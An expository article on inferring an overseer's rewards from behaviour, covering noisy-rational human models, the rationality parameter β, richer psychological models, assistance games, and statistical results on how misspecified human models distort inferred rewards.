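# When a simpler model of the human overseer gives safer inference about what people want

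## How a machine infers what people want from how they behave

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what that person does. A reward is a numerical score for each outcome, representing how much someone wants it. Researchers turned to inferring rewards because a machine that maximises a carelessly written one tends to find outcomes its designer never meant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. The alternative is for the machine to learn the reward from the behaviour, instructions or judgements of a person, called the overseer.

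A machine can infer what an overseer wants when they demonstrate a task, pick the better of two chatbot answers, push a robot's arm aside or hit its off switch. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these as choices from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it run, so their choice is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

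To infer the reward from the choice, the machine needs a human model, which is an assumed rule that gives the probability of each human action for each possible reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its probability for each reward, given the choice.

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is what the machine believed beforehand. The middle factor is the human model, which strongly affects what the machine infers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. If the human model assumes people do what they want, a year of daily smoking is overwhelming evidence that this person wants to smoke, but if the model allows for temptation, the same behavior also fits someone who wants to quit.

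No model of a human exactly matches the real person, and researchers call this mismatch misspecification. An engineer therefore has to choose among imperfect models, some very simple and others that include a good deal of psychology.

### The noisy-rational model

The first papers, around 2000, assumed that people act optimally. That assumption fails at the first slip, because a single wrong turn rules out every reward under which it was a wrong turn, including the true one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace how several groups then converged on the noisy-rational model, or Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

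P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ the overseer could have chosen. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the overseer picks the better option. At β = 0 the overseer chooses at random, and as β grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form of the noisy-rational formula by assuming only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available, and then taking the most spread-out probability distribution consistent with that assumption. A wider margin gives a lower β.

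With two options the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)]))

which is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and now, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a standard tool for training language models on human comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. Training then looks for the scores that make the marks most probable. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so comparisons alone cannot reveal whether both answers were good or both were bad.

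The value of β determines how strongly each observed choice affects the machine's conclusions. Suppose option A is worth either 2 units more or 2 units less to the overseer than option B, and the machine assigns even odds to the two possibilities. The overseer then picks A. At β = 1, this choice has probability 0.88 if A is the better option and 0.12 if it is the worse one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e², or about 7.4, so the machine becomes 88% sure that the overseer prefers A. At β = 5, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the same choice makes the machine 99.995% sure.

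β gets little attention for something so influential. According to Ghosal and colleagues, many papers leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it by rule of thumb. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, report that language-model training also usually uses one constant β for every annotator and comparison. They propose lowering β for comparisons that look biased, so that those comparisons count less.

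A wrong β is sometimes harmless, because β and the reward only appear multiplied together. A reward gap of 2 units at β = 5 produces the same behaviour as a gap of 10 units at β = 1. If the machine is free to rescale its rewards, a wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and the rescaled reward still ranks every option the same way. A wrong β can do harm when the size of the reward is fixed in advance, as in the example with A and B, or when a single β has to cover choices of very unequal reliability.

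Most behaviour comes in sequences, which researchers describe with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, a reward for every step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the reward likely to follow, and for demonstrations this value replaces r(c) in the formula. Much of the psychology concerns how people judge this value, since they can be wrong about what will follow or care too little about it.

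### Richer models of the overseer

A richer model builds such failings into the calculation. In an early example by Evans and colleagues, the person may hold false beliefs about the world and may be short-sighted through hyperbolic discounting, where a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those are worth $3.44 and $3.23 now, but on the thirtieth day they will prefer the $100.

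A simulated diner walks around a small grid that holds a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One version of the diner takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Another version has similar tastes but is aware of the weakness, so it takes a longer route to avoid temptation. The inference program uses Bayes' rule to estimate the diner's tastes, beliefs, short-sightedness and noise together. Given two outings that ended at a donut store and one that reached the café by the long route, it inferred a 0.59 probability that the diner preferred the café. A version of the program that didn't allow for short-sightedness inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise.

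Evans and colleagues then showed the same three outings to 50 people, and 54% of them judged that the diner preferred the café. This is weak support, because the margin of error was 7 points either way, which includes an even split, and because people were only guessing about a fictional diner. Their other examples also show a drawback of richer models. The long route equally fits a diner who set out for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and each psychological factor added to the model allows more explanations of this kind, which must then be ruled out with data.

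Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, produce a whole catalogue of biases by altering one term at a time in the calculation of value:

- Short-sightedness is a heavier discount on the future, or planning that stops after a few steps.
- Optimism inflates the odds of good outcomes.
- The illusion of control sharpens the odds, so that the person acts as if chance hardly mattered.
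- Loss aversion multiplies felt losses by a constant. If the constant is 2, losing 3 units hurts twice as much as winning 3 units pleases.

Some models relax other assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a film-watcher who is still finding out which genres they enjoy, so their early choices mislead. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the noisy-rational model, as most work still does, but gives every feature of a task its own β. Someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen may pay attention to the hot stove but forget about the bystanders. A β of zero for "distance to people" means that this feature did not affect the overseer's choice.

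### Assistance games and overseers who teach

The overseers described so far act as if no machine were learning from them. An overseer who knows about the machine may act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A better lesson would include where the spare beans are and what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

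Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning formalises this inference as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward that only the person knows. The rules don't require the person to teach the machine, but teaching often increases the reward. In one example, the person makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot starts with no idea of her tastes, two paperclips show it only that she prefers paperclips, not by how much. It then makes 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

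In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply pursue the goal, and pedagogic if they act so as to teach it. A literal robot assumes the person is literal and interprets the paperclips as ordinary work, while a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching and interprets them as a message. Adding teaching intent is therefore another way to make the model of the human richer, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) was an early attempt to build it into an assistance game. Researchers disagree about whether a robot should assume teaching intent. Milli and Dragan prove that the literal robot does better in the worst case, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a robot that assumes teaching responds better to the overseer's cues and is less prone to overconfidence, even if the assumption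 is inaccurate.

### What "cruder" and "safer" can mean

A "crude" human model can mean one with few parameters. The noisy-rational model has only β, while Evans and colleagues also need the diner's beliefs, how strongly the diner discounts, and whether the diner foresees this discounting. "Crude" can also mean that the model assumes nothing about how the overseer reasons about the machine. A literal model is crude in this sense even if it includes many biases. Finally, "crude" can mean that the model assumes a lot of noise (a low β).

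A model that assumes people always act optimally has no parameters describing the human, so no model is simpler in that respect, but it also allows for no noise in their behavior. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that this model is not robust to any misspecification, whereas the noisy-rational model tolerates many kinds.

"Safer" needs the same care. Go back to the choice between A and B, and suppose that the overseer's true β is 1, so that she picks the worse option 12% of the time. A machine that assumes β = 1 and a machine that assumes β = 5 both guess that she prefers what she picked, and both are right 88% of the time. On a count of right guesses there is nothing between them. Log loss, a penalty equal to minus the (natural) logarithm of the probability given to the truth, separates them sharply:

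| Assumed β | Penalty when she slips | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 1 (correct) | 2.13 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 1.19 |
| Choice ignored, even odds kept | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the machine overestimates the overseer's rationality by a factor of five, it does worse than if it had learned nothing. Underestimating it by the same factor wastes information but is still better than ignoring her. Ghosal and colleagues prove the general point that once the overseer makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as β, her assumed rationality, rises. They advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available.

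A model may be safer because it makes fewer confident errors, because it does better on average over the people it is likely to be used with, or because its worst case is less bad. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) make a similar distinction in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, which measures the gap between the assumed human model and the true one in two ways. One measure takes the largest gap over every situation and every possible reward. The other takes the average gap over the situations the person gets into, given the person's true reward. A model can do well on average and still be badly wrong in rare situations. For a film recommender the average probably matters most, but if nobody can undo the machine's mistakes, the rare situations deserve more weight.

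Predictive accuracy is how well a human model forecasts behaviour when the reward is known, and inferential accuracy is how well it recovers the reward when only behaviour is known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) gives a reason to expect the two to rise together, because a model that cannot explain what people do even given their reward has no hope of finding the reward from what they do. But good prediction does not guarantee good inference, since a model could correctly forecast that the smoker will smoke tomorrow while badly misjudging what this person wants.

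### When the fault lies elsewhere

A crude model of the human is also different from an incomplete list of candidate rewards. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a household robot whose owner likes cups to stay close to the table and pushes the arm to keep them there. None of the rewards the robot considers includes distance to the table. The robot cannot infer a goal that is missing from its list, however good its model of the human, and the usual methods will still choose one of the wrong rewards.

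Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot estimate β together with the reward. If the pushes look haphazard under every candidate reward, the robot estimates a low β and learns little from them. A low β may mean that the overseer is careless or that the candidates leave out a goal, and the robot can't tell which from β alone. Bobu and colleagues also concede that a long enough list of candidates may happen to explain the pushes fairly well, in which case the robot mistakes the effect of the missing goal for slight noise.

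The machine can also be wrong about which options the person had. Buying peanuts is evidence that a shopper prefers them to cashews only if the shop also had cashews. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that such errors can, in extreme cases, push a robot towards the opposite of the true reward, though some provably do no harm on average.

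## Statistical theory of why a truer model can infer goals less well

A richer model of the overseer usually matches human behavior more closely. But it also has more parameters to estimate or guess, and errors in those parameters cause errors in the inferred reward. The bias-variance decomposition is the standard way to weigh these two effects.

### The cost of estimating a bias

Suppose a machine estimates how much something is worth to an overseer. Call the true worth r and the estimate r̂. The estimate depends on which behaviour the machine happened to see, so it would come out differently with different observations. Call its average over all the sets of observations the machine might have had m. The error then has two parts:

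r̂ − r = (r̂ − m) + (m − r)

Square this and take the average. The cross term, 2(r̂ − m)(m − r), averages to zero, because m − r is a fixed number and r̂ − m is zero on average. That leaves

average squared error = (m − r)² + average of (r̂ − m)²

The first term is the squared bias, where "bias" means the machine's systematic error, not a human psychological bias. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate varies from one set of observations to another. When the task is to forecast new behaviour, there is a third term for the randomness in that behaviour, which no model can remove.

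Suppose an overseer rates films for a recommender and gives every film 0.5 points more than it is worth to them. The ratings also scatter, with a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. A crude machine takes the ratings at face value, so its estimates are 0.5 too high on average, which adds 0.25 to its expected squared error.

A machine with a richer model of the overseer tries to measure how generous their ratings are. To do this, it needs some films whose true worth to the overseer is known in another way, perhaps from what they thought of the film a month later. It averages the gap between rating and worth over n such films, then subtracts that average from every later rating. The average of n gaps has a variance of 4/n, so the correction adds that much variance to the machine's estimates. The scatter in each new rating affects both machines equally, so it drops out of the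 comparison.

| Films of known worth (n) | Cost of ignoring the generosity | Cost of estimating it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With fewer than 16 films, the crude machine is more accurate on average, even though its model of the overseer is false and the richer machine's model is true. The break-even number of films is the variance divided by the square of the bias, so it rises quickly as the bias shrinks. If the overseer were only 0.1 points too generous, the richer machine would need 400 films to match the crude one.

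It is hard to supply the machine with films whose worth it already knows. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on reward inference with wrong models, stress that nobody observes a person's values directly. Ratings alone reveal only the sum of a film's worth and the overseer's generosity, so a generous overseer's ratings of mediocre films look just like a strict overseer's ratings of good ones. If the machine has only ratings, n is effectively zero.

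Designers can get around this by taking the size of the bias from another source, such as a psychology experiment on other people. Suppose the experiment finds that people rate 1.2 points too generously, but the ratings the machine sees are only 0.5 too high. Subtracting 1.2 leaves the machine's estimate 0.7 too low, a squared bias of 0.49. That is almost twice the 0.25 from ignoring the bias, and collecting more ratings doesn't reduce it. In this example, a fixed correction helps only if it is between 0 and 1 point, or twice the true bias. To justify a correction, the designer therefore needs to know roughly how large the bias is as well as its direction.

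### What estimation converges to when the model is wrong

More data shrinks the variance, but it does nothing about a mistake in the model's assumptions. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, worked out where the estimate ends up in that case, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observations most probable. Write g(x) for the true probability of behaviour x and f(x|θ) for the model's probability when its parameters are θ. With enough observations, the average log probability under the model approaches its expected value, which Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, splits in two:

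E[log f(x|θ)] = E[log g(x)] − E[log (g(x) / f(x|θ))]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from forecasting with the model instead of the truth. So the estimate converges to the θ with the smallest divergence, which gives the model in the family closest to the true behaviour.

"Closest" here refers to behaviour, not reward. White writes that the estimate "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". In reward inference, this means that the estimated reward may or may not approach the true reward as the data grow.

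For example, an overseer might choose between a trashy film A and a better film B, which is worth 1 unit more to them. During the day they follow the noisy-rational model with β = 1 and pick A 27% of the time. Late at night they feel a pull towards A worth 2 units, which reverses the odds, so they pick A 73% of the time. The machine leaves out the pull and estimates a single reward gap from all the choices together.

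| Share of choices made at night | How often the overseer picks A | Inferred worth of A minus B (truth: −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | −0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 68% | +0.78 |
| 100% | 73% | +1.00 |

The overseer and the model are the same in every row, but the conclusion depends on when the machine observed the overseer. More data makes the machine more confident in whichever estimate it is converging to. The last row is the worst case because the model fits the choices perfectly but still gets the sign wrong. White also derived tests that can detect a misspecified model, but no test of fit could detect this misspecification from night-time choices alone.

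White also gave a formula for standard errors that stays valid when the model is wrong, and social scientists now widely use versions of it. Here it would correctly measure how tightly the estimate clusters around +1.00, but that doesn't help the overseer. King and Roberts (2015) argue more generally, in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, that a misspecified model still gives biased estimates of nearly every quantity a researcher might want from it, with or without the corrected standard errors.

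### The case for simple rules

Psychologists have made the most use of the variance side of the argument. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that people's rules of thumb often beat more thorough methods because they ignore information. In their example, the temperature in an invented town follows a cubic curve over the year, and they fit polynomials to 30 noisy readings. The degree-2 polynomial predicts better than the degree-10 one, even though only the degree-10 one can reproduce the true curve exactly. The degree-10 polynomial is flexible enough to also fit the noise, which differs from one sample of 30 readings to the next.

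The main example from human judgement is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person checks clues, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league, in order of reliability. The person decides using the first clue on which the cities differ and ignores the rest. Across 20 real data sets, take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, while multiple regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones.

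Chater and colleagues challenged this in 2003 by comparing take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods. Take-the-best matched or beat them when it learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind with more. Brighton replied that their test had included the cities used for training, which favours methods that overfit. When he tested on separate cities, take-the-best led at every sample size. His objection to their test seems right, since testing on separate data is the standard way to avoid favouring methods that overfit.

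But Gigerenzer and Brighton also report an artificial environment where take-the-best has no bias, yet is less accurate than a more laborious version that tracks how the clues depend on one another, because the simple rule has higher variance. So simplicity doesn't guarantee lower variance, and the rule has to suit its environment. Waters and Honenberger (2024) make a similar point about AI systems in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, arguing that extra bias improves accuracy only if it has the right direction, type and size.

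These contests also differ from reward inference in that researchers can look up the right answers. They can test a rule for estimating city populations on cities that weren't used to fit it, and find out how much complexity the data will support. They can't test inferences about an overseer's rewards this way, except in experiments where they assigned the rewards themselves. Outside the laboratory, they can only test how well a model forecasts behaviour.

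### Measured variance in models of human play

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) applies that kind of test to models of people. It pools ten studies of unrepeated two-player games, with 142 games and 13,863 choices. The researchers knew the payoffs, so the comparison covers only predictive accuracy.

The five leading models of such play each use one or both of two ideas, and every model in the table below uses both. The first is the noisy-rational formula, where β is called "precision". The second is limited depth of reasoning, where a level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, a level-2 player responds to players at lower levels, and so on. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with many splits. The score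 is an exponent of ten, so a score of 110 means the model made the test choices 10¹¹⁰ times as probable as random guessing did.

| Model | Parameters | Score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 ± 1.0 |
| Levels 0 to 2, the original model | 5 | 108.7 ± 0.6 |
| Any number of levels, following a Poisson distribution | 2 | 110.5 ± 0.3 |
| Levels 0 to 3, with possibly wrong beliefs about other players' precision | 7 | 113.5 ± 1.5 |
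| The same, with a separate precision for each level | 9 | 113.2 ± 1.5 |

A two-parameter model beat the original five-parameter one by a factor of about 66, but the seven-parameter model beat the two-parameter one by a factor of about 1,000. Going from seven parameters to nine gained nothing. The seven-parameter model's interval is nearly six times as wide, though, and Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that the most flexible models are prone to overfitting.

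The two models with two parameters differ by 23 powers of ten, so counting parameters is a poor way to judge a model. The better one gains its advantage from the psychological idea that people differ in how many steps ahead they think, and it needs only one number, the average, to describe the whole spread of depths.

The fitted parameters also show why it is risky to read psychology off a model that predicts well. One parameter in the five-parameter model represents how precise level-2 players believe level-1 players to be. Its fitted value was 0.05, while the fitted value for level-1 players' actual precision was 0.16. Taken literally, this means that level-2 players underestimate the precision of level-1 players. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a more likely explanation. The original model assumes that level-2 players expect only level-1 opponents, but real players may also expect some random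 ones, and a very low precision was the closest the model could get to that mixture. This is an example of White's closest fit, in which a parameter with a psychological name absorbed an error elsewhere in the model.

### Forecasting well and inferring badly

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does dull work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys dull work correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. The true theory could predict all 100, but if its account of the plan is slightly wrong and it mispredicts two days, it does worse than the false theory.

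Log loss is a finer measure than counting correct days, and it would often favour the true theory, but only if that theory predicts fairly well. Suppose the enjoyment theory gives dull work a probability of 0.99 every day. Its total log loss over the 100 days is about 5.6, mostly from day 100. The true theory beats this only if it gives the person's actual behaviour a probability above roughly 0.946 on a typical day. Steinhardt and Evans cite the language models of the time as a precedent. Linguists had good reason to believe that sentences have a tree structure, but models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better.

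The mistake matters once circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the enjoyment theory predicts that the person will keep doing the dull work, and an assistant built on that theory might try to help by finding them more of it.

In that example the data favour the wrong theory. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, the error comes from the crude human model. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing brings an unknown reward that drops very slightly with each day of delay. She puts it off until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a program that assumes noisy-rational behaviour, with the amount of noise left open, infers with very high confidence that she doesn't care about the paper. A second program that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never reaches that confidence. When Alice does the work,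 the first program's estimate jumps back to about where it started, because it can explain the whole sequence only as noise.

The noise term protects the crude model against occasional slips, but it gave little protection against six slips in the same direction. The noisy-rational formula treats each day's choice as independent, and six independent accidents in a row are unlikely. An assistant that acted on day six might have cleared the paper from Alice's calendar. However, the comparison favoured the richer program, because it had been given Alice's actual bias. The example doesn't test a program that allows for the wrong bias, or for the right one at the wrong strength.

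Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is another smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or is sure he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour, even in hypothetical situations that no one will ever observe. Unlimited data on his choices therefore wouldn't show whether he values smoking, and Steinhardt and Evans think people use their knowledge of addiction to decide.

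### Nine observations and two models

Milli and Dragan prove that one model of a human can predict behaviour better than another but infer goals less well. They score each model in two ways on a set of examples in which the person's goal is known. The predictive likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each behaviour, given the goal. The inferential likelihood is the product of the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to each true goal, given the behaviour. Their proof is an example of nine observations, with two goals and three behaviours, called a, b and c.

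| Goal | Behaviour | Times observed | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | b | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | b | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | c | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. Model 2 has b and c the wrong way round for goal 2. Multiplying over the nine observations gives predictive likelihoods of

- model 1: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 64/19,683
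- model 2: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 16/19,683

so model 1 predicts four times better.

For inference, Milli and Dragan start from even odds between the goals. Under both models, behaviour a occurs only with goal 1 and behaviour c only with goal 2, so those six observations identify the goal with certainty and contribute a factor of 1 each. The inferences differ only for the three observations of b, one from goal 1 and two from goal 2. Under model 1, b is equally likely with either goal, so the true goal gets a probability of 1/2 each time and the product is 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, b is twice as likely with goal 2, so goal 1 gets 1/3 and goal 2 gets 2/3. The product is (1/3) × (2/3)², which is 4/27, or 0.148, so model 2 infers the goals better.

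The paper gives (1/3) × (2/3)³ for model 2, which equals 8/81, or 0.099. This is less than 1/8 and would contradict the claim. But the exponent should be 2, because only two of the observations of b come from goal 2, and the proof works with that correction.

Bayes' rule shows where model 1's advantage went. For any model,

P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) = P(goal | behaviour) × P(behaviour)

If two models share the same prior, P(goal) cancels in the comparison. The ratio of their predictive likelihoods therefore equals the ratio of their inferential likelihoods times a ratio for how well each predicts the overall frequency of the behaviours, regardless of goal. In this example, the ratios are 4 = 0.84 × 4.74. Model 1's entire lead comes from predicting more accurately how common a, b and c are, and it is slightly worse at inferring goals.

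The example depends on a questionable prior, however. Milli and Dragan assume even odds between the goals, while their data contain three examples of goal 1 and six of goal 2. With a prior of 1/3 and 2/3 to match, an observation of b gives goal 2 a probability of 2/3 under model 1 and 4/5 under model 2. The inferential likelihoods become

- model 1: (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148
- model 2: (1/5) × (4/5)² = 0.128

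and the better predictor is now also better at inference. Model 2 only won the first time because it doubled the probability of b under goal 2, and goal 2 happened to be more common in the data than the prior assumed. Its two errors cancelled. The claim survives, since Milli and Dragan only say that such settings exist, but this particular setting says more about bad priors than about human models.

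The effect doesn't need a bad prior, though. Suppose people walk to one of two destinations, each chosen half the time. At a junction they turn towards the right one 80% of the time, and 90% of them walk slowly wherever they are going. Model S knows the 80% but knows nothing about speed, so it gives slow and fast even odds. Model R has the speeds exactly right but thinks that people turn the right way 95% of the time. The average log losses per walker are:

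| | Forecasting speed and turn | Inferring the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Model S | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Model R | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Even with a correct prior, Model R is better at forecasting what people do and worse at inferring where they want to go. Modeling speed correctly improves only the forecasts, because speed carries no information about the destination. A psychologically detailed model might have the same problem, since much of what makes people predictable is habit and style that have little to do with their goals.

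Milli and Dragan suggest that this gap may explain why, in their data from human demonstrators, a model of teaching was better at predicting people's behavior but worse at inferring their goals. Fitting the human model directly to the inferential likelihood could address this, but they note that it is harder to compute because the denominator in Bayes' rule sums over every possible reward and changes whenever the model does. It also requires training examples labeled with the person's goal.

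### What a correct model guarantees

If a machine's human model and prior are both correct, no other machine can have a lower expected log loss. Let p be the true probability of each goal given some behaviour. The machine with the correct model and prior calculates p. Suppose another machine calculates q. Its expected extra loss is the average of log(p/q), with the goals drawn from p. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. The average of q/p is the sum of p × (q/p), which is the sum of q over the goals where p is above zero, so it is at most 1. The average of log(q/p) is therefore at most 0, and since the extra loss is minus this average, it can't be negative. This holds for every behaviour and therefore on average over all of them.

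A truer human model can therefore do worse than its rival on this measure only if some error remains. The model may be truer than its rival but still partly wrong, as model R was in its forecasts taken as a whole. The prior may be wrong, as in the nine observations, or the list of candidate rewards may leave out what the overseer wants. The guarantee also holds only on average, over people whose goals follow the prior, so a correct model can do worse than a crude one on a particular person with unusual goals. The proof does not cover the worst case.

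In the film example, the crude machine did better below 16 films even though the richer machine's model of the overseer was true. But the richer machine used the raw average of the gaps, which amounts to treating every level of generosity as equally plausible beforehand. Suppose its prior is instead that overseers' biases are normally distributed around zero with variance 0.25. Applying Bayes' rule then shrinks the raw average towards zero, and if the scatter is also normal, the expected squared error after n films falls to 1/(4 + n/4). With no films this is 0.25, the same as for the crude machine. With 16 films it is 0.125, half the earlier error of either machine, and it is lower than both at every sample size in between. The advantage depends on having the right prior for the bias. If the prior instead puts nearly all its weight on overseers being 1.2 points too generous, 16 films will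 barely move the estimate, and the error will again be about 0.49.

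## Proofs on how errors in the human model reach the inferred reward

White's result doesn't limit how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, however much data the machine has. If small errors in the human model caused only small errors in the reward, designers could expect better inferences each time they improved the model. Hong and colleagues prove that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward, but a second theorem of theirs partly restores the guarantee under extra assumptions. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University use a different approach and reach a more pessimistic conclusion.

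Hong and colleagues describe a reward by one or more numbers, θ. The true value is θ\*, and the machine infers θ̃ by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between θ̃ and θ\*, and the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions.

### A small error in the model that ruins the inference

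The first theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any human model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, in every situation and for every reward, but whose reward the machine gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards.

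In the paper's example, a person makes one choice, a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ). Low numbers are best when θ is near 0 and high numbers when θ is near 1. The machine assumes noisy-rational behaviour with β = 1 and observes the person pick 0.99. (The paper uses exactly 1, but the reward there is zero for every θ below 1, so the number must be slightly lower.) Under the model, the probability density at 0.99 is 1.57 if θ is near 1 and 0.59 if θ is near 0, so the machine infers that θ is near 1.

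Now suppose the person follows the model except for one quirk. If their θ is below 0.001, they are irrationally drawn to a tiny window around 0.99, and are a billion times as likely to choose a value there as the model predicts. Picking 0.99 is then overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0. The machine doesn't know about the quirk, so its error is almost the full range of θ.

The quirk hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, because the window can be extremely narrow. If it is 10⁻¹² wide, a person with θ near 0 picks a number inside it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence from the model is about 0.012. A narrower window makes both figures smaller. The general proof puts a window like this around every action in the data, for one true reward chosen to be far from the machine's estimate.

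The "half" in the theorem is slightly too strong. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the machine infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25, which is a quarter of the maximum. But an error of a quarter of the maximum is always achievable, so the corrected result is nearly as worrying.

Hong and colleagues think this situation is unlikely in practice, and the numbers support this view. The person's quirk has to fall exactly on the actions that the machine happened to see. The theorem requires each observed action to be the person's most likely one, but when actions are continuous, the person may still rarely choose anything close to it. In the example, the person picks something outside the window 99.94% of the time, and the quirk then makes no difference to the inference. The construction also fails with a short list of options, because a person who overvalued one of them a billionfold would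 choose it noticeably more often. But where the theorem applies, it applies to every human model, so adding psychology to the model gives no protection.

### A limit on the error

The second theorem adds an assumption called strong log-concavity. Take any one choice, and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The curve must have a single peak and must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Hong and colleagues explain the idea with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to prefer vanilla. Under this assumption,

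expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average is over the situations that the person gets into, given their true reward.

With unlimited data, the model's average log loss on the person's behaviour is lowest at θ̃. Because of the curvature, the loss at θ\* is higher by at least c/2 times the squared error. The loss at θ\* is also exactly the divergence above the lowest loss any forecaster could achieve, so c/2 times the squared error can't be more than the divergence. This proof needs only the assumed model to be log-concave, which a designer can check. The published proof also assumes log-concavity for the person.

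How useful the limit is depends on c. For a choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is P(A) × P(B), which is smallest when the gap in reward is largest. 2/c is 19 if the gap can be up to 2 units either way, and 301 if it can be up to 5.

In the example of the overseer who feels a pull towards trashy films late at night, we assume that the gap is at most 2 units either way. When the overseer makes 10% of their choices at night, the divergence is 0.005, so the theorem bounds the squared error at 0.10, and the actual squared error is 0.05. When they make all their choices at night, the bound is 8.8 and the actual squared error is 4. The bound is then almost uninformative, because the largest possible squared error in this setting is 9.

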